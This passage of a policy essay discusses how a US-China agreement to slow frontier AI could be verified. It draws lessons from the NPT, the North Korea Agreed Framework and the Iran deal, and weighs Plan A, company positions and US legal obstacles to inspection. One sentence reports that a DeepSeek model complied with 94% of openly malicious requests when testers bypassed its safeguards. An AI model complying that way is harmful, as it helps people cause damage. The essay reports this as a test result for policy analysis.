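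A leader that expected a breakout to bring permanent military superiority would not give that up for any realistic stream of benefits. Delivering benefits in instalments can discourage smaller violations, but inspections and a credible response have to deter those that could bring a decisive advantage.

### Three exchanges of benefits for inspection

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons technology, which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on by the end of 1966. Countries without the weapons objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and several of them could have built a bomb within a decade. As Stafford and Trager recount, the superpowers began revising the draft in late 1967. The United Nations General Assembly approved it in June 1968, after negotiators had added articles promising access to civilian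 nuclear technology. The treaty took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to disarm, with no deadline.

Stafford and Trager think their model fits this case. Some countries were close enough to a weapon to worry the superpowers, but most were far enough away to accept help with nuclear power instead. They acknowledge that the political scientist Dane Swango rejects the view that the treaty was a trade, partly because the United States also helped some countries outside it.

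The results are mixed too. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the system has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, calls the system "one of the last points of stability that we have" in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction*.

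The 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea was a more direct exchange. North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange the construction of two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. It also agreed to arrange the delivery of 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. North Korea did not have to account fully for its earlier nuclear activity until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before it received the key nuclear components.

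That point never came. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Two months later, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a different route to the bomb. North Korea denied having made the admission. The oil shipments stopped at the end of the year, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 2006. The freeze at Yongbyon had held for about eight years, but inspectors at one declared site could not rule out a second programme elsewhere.

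Iran's agreement with six powers and the European Union, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), had the most detailed terms. Iran would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant for ten years. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. Monitoring would last longer, with surveillance of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. The UN, the European Union and the United States would lift many sanctions once the IAEA had verified Iran's first steps.

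The United States left the agreement in 2018. According to Britain, France and Germany (E3, 2025), Iran had exceeded all its limits since 2019. By September 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 48 times the permitted amount.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the UN sanctions returned that September. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). By 19 November, inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The IAEA can no longer account for the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that Iran had before the strikes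 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 12 November, the Assembly of Experts, an Iranian clerical body, urged the country's leaders to consider leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty (The Insider, *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами*).

In all three cases, stronger states had weaker ones inspected and could cut off fuel, trade or technology if they found a violation. In an AI agreement, a weaker state would be monitoring a stronger one. The closest parallel in these agreements to an AI leader's promise is the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, and they still have their weapons more than 50 years later. The AI leader would have to want the limit for its own safety, or receive benefits it could not easily replace.

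### Designing the exchange

The main design choices can each fail in a recognisable way.

| Choice | How it fails | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | One country gets what it wants early and delays the rest | It asks to postpone its first difficult step |
| Instalments | A late payment leads to a delay in return | The two governments explain the same backlog differently |
| Automatic suspension | A weak complaint ends the agreement, or nobody dares to complain | Inspectors report a problem and neither government acts |
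| Rules for disputes | A breakout succeeds while experts argue | The accused country keeps using the disputed method |
| Review and end dates | Countries prepare for the end instead of a renewal | Orders for chips due just after the end date rise sharply |
| Exit | A country prepares in secret and then gives notice | Inspectors wait longer for visas and access |

Steps that a country cannot reverse should come in small pieces or late in the process. The leader can end a pause in a day, but it cannot take back model weights or information that inspectors have read. A reasonable order would start with approving the equipment and counting both countries' chips. A third party would then take custody of the closing payment, the leader would slow down, and the regular benefits would begin once inspectors had confirmed the slowdown. The Iran deal similarly linked sanctions relief to verified steps.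 The Agreed Framework left the full accounting of North Korea's past nuclear activity until late, and it collapsed before inspectors could complete that accounting.

Each instalment should be small enough that the country providing it could bear to lose it. Hosted access can be provided a day at a time, but a power reactor is hard to divide because it is worth little until it is almost complete. The parties should also agree in advance how late an instalment can be before it counts as a violation, and whether the other country may then delay something of equal value.

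The Iran deal had an unusual rule for restoring sanctions, known as snapback. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any participating state could report serious non-compliance, and sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under this rule a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback on 28 August 2025. Three weeks later, four Council members voted to keep sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*.

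The sanctions returned on time, but Iran did not accept the result. The Iranian government called the move illegal in its *Statement by the Foreign Ministry of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and said that the resolution's restrictions would end on 18 October 2025 as planned. Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025) reports that Iran also disputed whether the complaint was valid. Even when an automatic rule prevents a vote from blocking the penalty, the parties can still disagree about whether the rule applied.

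Copying snapback would be risky for an agreement between the United States and China. Both are permanent members of the Security Council, so either could file a complaint and then veto the resolution continuing the benefits. Requiring a finding by the inspectorate before any automatic suspension would be safer. The response could also be partial at first. If the leader refused access to one site, for example, a tenth of the closing payment might pass to the follower. If the follower broke its chip freeze, the leader might stop adding hosted capacity before cutting off what hospitals already use. Resolution 2231 similarly protected contracts that companies had signed before sanctions returned, as long as the contracts complied with the deal.

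Inspections should continue even when benefits are suspended. The resolution records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so the penalty put the remaining cooperation at risk. A break in monitoring would be particularly damaging for an AI agreement because the leader in the running example could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about six days if it could use half of its chips together. A third party should therefore control the cameras and computing logs and keep them running throughout any dispute.

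The permanent punishment in Stafford and Trager's model is also too harsh when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose inspectors have a 1% chance each month of wrongly reporting a serious violation. Over 19 months, roughly the length of Gan's baseline agreement, the chance of at least one false report is 17%. With a 5% monthly error rate, it is 62%. A single finding should lead to a closer inspection, such as re-running the disputed training work, and only a confirmed violation should end the agreement.

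Some disputes will be about what the rules mean. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's Plan A, discusses a scene in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the work is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they reach a deal. The essay objects that governments will hesitate to sign an agreement that has no procedure for such cases. It adds that a missile launch is a clear signal, while recognizing dangerous AI progress would depend on experts who disagree. In a reply, the scenario's defenders say that transparency and mutual vulnerability would still be better than the present situation, and they invite proposals for a better procedure.

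The Iran deal did have a timetable for resolving complaints. *英法德启动“伊核协议”争议解决程序,状告伊朗违约*, an article on the complaint that the three European countries made in 2020, describes it. A joint commission of the parties had up to 30 days to resolve a complaint, including time for a three-member advisory board to give a non-binding opinion, and then five more days to consider that opinion. The Security Council then had 30 days, so the whole process could take about 65 days. But more than five and a half years passed between the European complaint of January 2020 and the return of UN sanctions, mostly because governments kept trying to negotiate.

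Even 65 days would be too long in the running example. If the follower broke out and the leader waited for the procedure to finish, its response window would shrink from 8.6 months to about 6.5, below the 6.9 needed for an agreement at Gan's prices. An AI agreement would need to settle factual questions within a week or two. Questions about permitted research could take longer if the accused country stopped the disputed work in the meantime. To discourage complaints meant only to slow a rival, each country could request only a fixed number of these stops a year.

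How often the countries review the exchange should depend on how fast AI is developing. Ministers from the Iran deal's parties were due to meet every two years, which is longer than a joint pause lasts in either of Gan's cases here. A monthly technical review could update the chip counts, the follower's catch-up time and the amount of monitoring needed. The countries should decide whether to renew at least one full response window before the end date, so that both have time to prepare if either refuses.

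The decision to restore UN sanctions on Iran came late. The power to restore them was due to expire in October 2025, and the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* describes how talks on extending it failed in August. The three European governments offered a short extension and moved to restore sanctions before the power expired. Without the deadline they might have waited longer. An AI agreement could soften the effect of its end date by letting inspections continue after the limit on pace expires, just as some monitoring in Iran was supposed to outlast the limits on enrichment.

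A country that wants to leave the agreement should have to give notice, and the limits and inspections should still apply during the notice period. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed to need only one more day. An AI agreement should therefore require a country that suspends its withdrawal to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

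The notice should also be long enough for the other country to respond. If the follower had six months to answer a breakout by the leader, as in the earlier example, three months' notice would give it half that time to prepare while inspectors were still present. The leader could use the same three months to assemble data and plan its next training run, since neither would break a limit on computing, so inspectors would need the right to ask about such preparations from the day the leader gave notice. If the leader left early, the closing payment would go to the follower.

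## Whether the governments and companies would accept it

Exit rules matter only if both governments sign. By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither had agreed to slow down, and their published joint commitments on AI contained no limit for inspectors to check.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

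In May 2026, President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start the current dialogue on AI. The two governments had last held official talks on the subject two years earlier (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Treasury Secretary Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the new dialogue. Their first session took place in September, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

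After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks by the end of November. The announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Beijing calls it "AI". Both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither announcement mentions verification. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to work out how the incident channel would operate, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

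Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a first step towards a limit on test scores. But the countries could exchange methods without revealing results, and the follower would still learn nothing about models the leader keeps in-house.

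The main AI result of the Shenzhen meeting was a reported agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. Bessent described it in an interview, but none of the written statements released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement would also be hard to verify, because a commander who approves every recommendation from a machine is still involved on paper.

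Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. If he believes his own figure, he has less reason to worry about being overtaken, but he may also think he has more to lose by letting inspectors in.

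His tone was softer in November, when he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules did not destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). But on the same trip he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA). Bessent had given the usual American argument in September: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit, *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

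Xi has called for cooperation on risks and for AI to remain under human control, but neither commits China to a slower pace. His government also prefers a different forum. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman supporting a central role for the United Nations. Xi proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in 2025, possibly based in Shanghai, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies (Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*).

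The two governments are also negotiating with little trust. In early September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or units of text, from American models, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Washington then tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

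### The bargaining dilemma

When the heads of several American AI companies called for stricter regulation in September, the American and Chinese governments each at first saw the call as a plan to help the other. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a conspiracy to give China an advantage. Chinese officials and state-backed media called the warnings scaremongering meant to benefit the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.

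Both suspicions stem from a problem that the newsletter writer Dave Friedman describes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, while Beijing would see terms that preserve a decisive American lead as containment. Verification can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but it doesn't make either government willing to accept a division of power it objects to. Even if both governments feared the same disaster, they might not agree on who should be ahead while they prevent it.

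Washington will insist on some minimum lead, and Beijing will tolerate a lead only up to some maximum. An agreement is possible only if Washington's minimum is no larger than Beijing's maximum. For example, if Washington wants to stay at least six months ahead and Beijing will accept a gap of no more than four months (both numbers are invented), no lead is acceptable to both.

Inspecting the leader could raise Beijing's maximum. With less reason to fear a sudden leap, it might accept a gap of seven months. The six-month lead in the running example would then suit both countries. But one-sided monitoring could also raise Washington's minimum. The American government might want an extra two months to make up for leaked secrets and its limited information about Chinese compliance. With a minimum of eight months and a maximum of seven, there would again be no lead that both countries would accept.

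Friedman argues that the Chinese state is good at financing infrastructure and directing companies, but badly suited to independent auditing and truthful disclosure of work linked to the military. The United States has stronger legal institutions and more private expertise, but is slower to direct its companies. Although Friedman does not discuss it, one-sided monitoring has an advantage here because it needs openness mainly from the United States, which is better at it, while reciprocal inspection needs openness from both countries. Beijing could also present the agreement at home as a constraint on American power, which would make it look less like containment.

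One-sided monitoring makes the dilemma worse for Washington. American officials say they cannot slow down because China would continue, and inspecting American laboratories would not address that concern. A president would have to explain why foreign inspectors could enter data centres in Texas while Americans could not enter any in China. The United States could ask for payment, but its officials would probably find money harder to defend at home than equal access. Washington is currently more reluctant than Beijing even to discuss restraint, so making Beijing more willing may not help much.

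### Plan A as a reciprocal alternative

The most detailed reciprocal proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays the arrival of AI far more capable than humans from 2030 to 2040.

Both countries would declare their data centres and fit monitoring equipment to about 99% of the world's AI compute. Astral Codex Ten relays an estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips, which makes the declarations plausible. The monitoring is much further off. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, although the scenario allows only about three years for all of it.

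Companies would also have to publish their research, and an international body called the Consortium would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. From about 2030, progress in software would pause while the number of chips kept growing. Friedman reports that individual authors gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimated a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

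*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research organisation Forethought, objects mainly to the growing stock of chips. The concern is that if the agreement broke down after years of building data centres, an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could happen much faster than if the countries had never paused. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes it about five times as fast. Gan assumes that four times the compute doubles research speed, which gives a smaller but still large effect.

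| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Time for a year's advance, AI Futures Project estimate | Time for a year's advance, Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | about 15 days | about 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | less than a day | under 4 days |

A short agreement largely avoids this. In the running example, a joint pause lasts about six months, during which compute doubles. Research would then restart 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, depending on which of the two assumptions is right.

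Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. If one country cheated, the other would destroy its data centres and expect to lose its own in return.

Forethought doubts that either government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy both countries' data centres or join the race with its own intact. Destroying them would cause enormous economic damage. It would also leave China further behind, because each country keeps some chips in storage in proportion to what it owned before the deal. In 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Without the active data centres, those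 shares would be 80% and 8%, widening the US lead from less than two to one to ten to one. A one-sided agreement needs no such threat from the follower, but a follower that finds a violation has little to threaten the leader with.

The same figures show why Forethought fears that Plan A would strengthen China. China has a tenth as much compute as the United States before the deal and more than half as much by 2040. It would also have access to the best published algorithms. If the agreement collapsed then, China would have a much better chance of winning the race. Forethought still thinks Plan A would reduce the danger from AI itself by more than it would increase the danger of Chinese dominance.

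One alternative in the same essay is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This would keep the ten-to-one ratio in the running example, which Washington might like and Beijing would probably resist. It would also make secrecy more important, since better software leaks to the follower more easily than chips do.

Critics also doubt that China would see a need for Plan A. *AI 2040* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and much else. A confident government might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid falling behind. One of Plan A's authors conceded that this would weaken the case for expecting China to join, though it would make American interest more likely. In general, he wrote, the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the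 leader.

That reply is a problem for one-sided monitoring, which puts most of the burden on the leader, the party with less reason to sign. The reply suggests that the leader is most likely to accept inspection when it believes its lead is disappearing, or when it fears its own systems more than the follower's.

Plan A deliberately has no procedure for disputes over what research to ban, and lets countries bargain over each case instead. An agreement that only checked a fixed limit would have fewer such disputes, but the parties would still have to renegotiate the limit whenever better algorithms made it out of date.

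### What the companies want

Anthropic has argued both for a larger American lead and for slower development. Its *2028* (May 2026) argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. The company supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. It expects companies in both countries to release models sooner and with less testing if the race is close. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the chip controls and the limits on distillation, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

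In September, Amodei called for pacing frontier development and argued that this would require cooperation with China. ChinaTechNews reports that he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. These positions are compatible from an American point of view, because a large lead gives the leader room to slow down. The Chinese government may see them as a plan to slow development only after the United States has secured its lead.

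A lead as long as Anthropic wants may be impossible while diffusion continues at its present rate. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower's lag cannot exceed 1/δ, where δ is the rate of diffusion, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy. This ceiling is about 7.6 months when the model is fitted to a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time. For a one-year lead, the leader would have to cut diffusion by at least 37%. Inspections that leaked enough to increase diffusion by a quarter would lower the ceiling to about six months. A company that shares Anthropic's goal would therefore have good reason to oppose inspectors who might pass on its methods, even if it supported the limit they were checking.

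Anthropic's paper also gives a reason to check the follower too. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. An agreement that inspects only American companies would do nothing about this, and those companies would complain that it penalised the more careful developers.

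Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Amodei in calling for stricter regulation. On 22 November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay warning against handing control of society to AI, according to VOA. But supporting regulation is not the same as agreeing to foreign inspection, and companies that sell chips have different interests from those that train models. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to relax its export controls. Nvidia would presumably also lobby against a freeze on new chips.

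Companies could also lose customers who want privacy. Under Plan A, monitors could read most of the requests that people send to AI systems. *AI 2040* says the plan would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stores their data, compared with up to 100 billion without that guarantee. A co-author said the plan would still work with a much larger private share. Under one-sided monitoring, only the leader's customers would face a foreign monitor, so its companies could lose business to rivals elsewhere. Inspectors could avoid much of this problem by counting chips and re-running training samples without reading customers' requests.

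### Foreign inspectors in private American companies

A US president could promise to admit inspectors, but private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Friedman points out that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties require the Senate's consent, which takes a two-thirds majority. A few politicians want far more than inspection. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause in advanced AI development. But an agreement that opened American companies to China without the same access in return would be very hard to get through the Senate.

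The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Congress can still make inspections compulsory, and has already done so for international inspectors.

The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an international organisation inspects ordinary chemical plants. The US Senate consented to the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Under a 1998 act of Congress, if an American company refuses a routine inspection, officials can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. If the company refuses a challenge inspection, which another country requests because it suspects a violation, officials need a criminal warrant based on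 probable cause.

Foreign inspectors have visited private American chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 2000, so the Constitution does not rule out inspections of this kind. But the inspections began about seven years after the United States signed the convention in January 1993. Congress would have to pass the necessary law well before a short AI pause began.

The 1998 act also lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security. In an AI agreement, the same exception could make surprise visits almost useless, because the leader could claim that every frontier laboratory matters to national security. The agreement would need to limit the exception, for example by requiring the leader to switch off the disputed chips or offer other evidence within a few days.

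In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a company might claim compensation if a compulsory inspection destroyed their value. The 1998 act allows such claims against the American government over the actions of chemical inspectors. AI companies would have more to lose than most chemical plants, so a leaked training method could lead to a far larger claim than a leaked chemical process.

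US export law is another obstacle. It can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as an export to that person's country. An engineer who explained a restricted system to a Chinese inspector without a licence could be committing an offence. The law implementing the agreement would have to exempt whatever inspectors need to see.

Congress could avoid arguments over individual warrants by making consent to inspection a condition of a licence. Any company that wanted to operate a very large data centre or train a model above a certain size would have to accept inspectors. Companies could still challenge the condition in court, but they would know the terms before they built anything.

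### Equal rules with unequal effects

Both governments say they want reciprocity. Bessent used the word in his November speech, and the Chinese foreign ministry uses it to describe the AI dialogue. An openly one-sided agreement would contradict these public statements. Equal rules would be easier to defend, and they could still direct most of the checking at the leader.

An agreement could apply the same standard of detection to both countries. If inspectors must have a 95% chance of finding a forbidden run of 10²⁷ operations, they need about 380 checks in the leader's country and 37 in the follower's. American inspectors or their representatives would get access to China, which helps to answer Washington's main objection. Beijing would have to open far fewer sites than Washington, but even 37 checks could be hard to accept for a government that wants to conceal military work.

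Equal limits are harder to choose, because the same dilemma arises in deciding how high to set them. Suppose the leader uses 5 million of its 10 million H100-equivalents for research, and the follower uses 500,000 of its 1 million.

| Rule for both countries | Leader's research chips | Follower's research chips | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 500,000 chips | 500,000 | 500,000 | Washington: the follower catches up |
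| No more than 1 million chips | 1 million | 500,000 | Both: the lead is smaller than one wants and larger than the other does |
| No more than 5% of each stock | 500,000 | 50,000 | Beijing: the gap becomes permanent |

Under Gan's assumption, the first rule would cut the leader's research speed to 32% of its former level and leave the follower's unchanged. Both would then research at the same speed, and diffusion would gradually close the gap. Under the second rule, the leader's own research would be about 41% faster than the follower's, until the follower moved more of its chips to research. The third would leave the leader about three times as fast as the follower. A ceiling of around 1 million seems the most promising of these, since it slows the leader sharply without removing its whole advantage.

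Nuclear safeguards provide a precedent for a leading country accepting inspections it could have avoided. In 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to international inspectors, partly to reassure countries that feared the Non-Proliferation Treaty would put their own industries at a disadvantage. The resulting agreement took effect in 1980 and excludes sites linked to national security. China later made a similar offer. The inspections were mostly symbolic because both countries already had nuclear weapons, but they show that a government may accept checks on itself to make unequal rules easier for others to accept. A similar offer on AI could sensibly start with civilian data centres.

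### Who the inspectors could be

Washington would find inspectors from third countries easier to accept than Chinese ones, although some risk of espionage would remain. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars anyone from the accusing or accused country from serving on a challenge inspection team, but the accusing country may send an observer if the accused country agrees. For AI, the follower's observer could help choose which chips to check and watch inspectors seal the samples, without entering rooms where staff discuss research.

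Finding suitable countries would be difficult. Those with the most relevant expertise include Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which supply essential parts of the American chip industry, so Beijing might doubt their independence. Friedman argues that such countries would also want something for themselves, like access to technology, exemptions or security guarantees. He makes the same point about Canada and Mongolia, which Plan A treats as convenient locations for other countries' data centres.

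Each government could choose half the inspectors from a list of third-country experts and reject a limited number of the other's choices. Unlimited vetoes would allow the leader to delay an inspection by rejecting every name. A common fund would need to pay the inspectors, because neither government would easily trust a team that depended on the other for money.

A group of middle powers could run the whole inspectorate, but the inspectorate's authority should be narrow. *AI 2040* questions whether the United States or China would let other countries cast the deciding vote on what AI research to allow, and predicts that China would object to any body in which democracies could outvote it. The middle powers could avoid much of this dispute by reporting only facts, such as the number of chips at a site or whether a re-run computation matched its log. The US and Chinese governments would decide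 how to respond to a violation, following rules they had agreed beforehand.

Such a group might also suit both governments, though they disagree about international institutions. Trump opposes global regulation, and China wants a central role for the United Nations. A small inspectorate under contract to both governments would have no power to write rules for anyone else. China might accept it if the United Nations received its public reports.

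Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections. His list includes notifications in both directions, managed access to declared civilian clusters, common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities, and some relief from export controls if China meets agreed conditions. The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods would fit at the start of this list. The next step could be a trial at one civilian data centre in each country. Inspectors from third countries would count the chips and test whether they can confirm that the site does only inference. If the equipment worked, the parties could add sites in proportion to each country's chips, so the leader would receive ten visits for each one to the follower.
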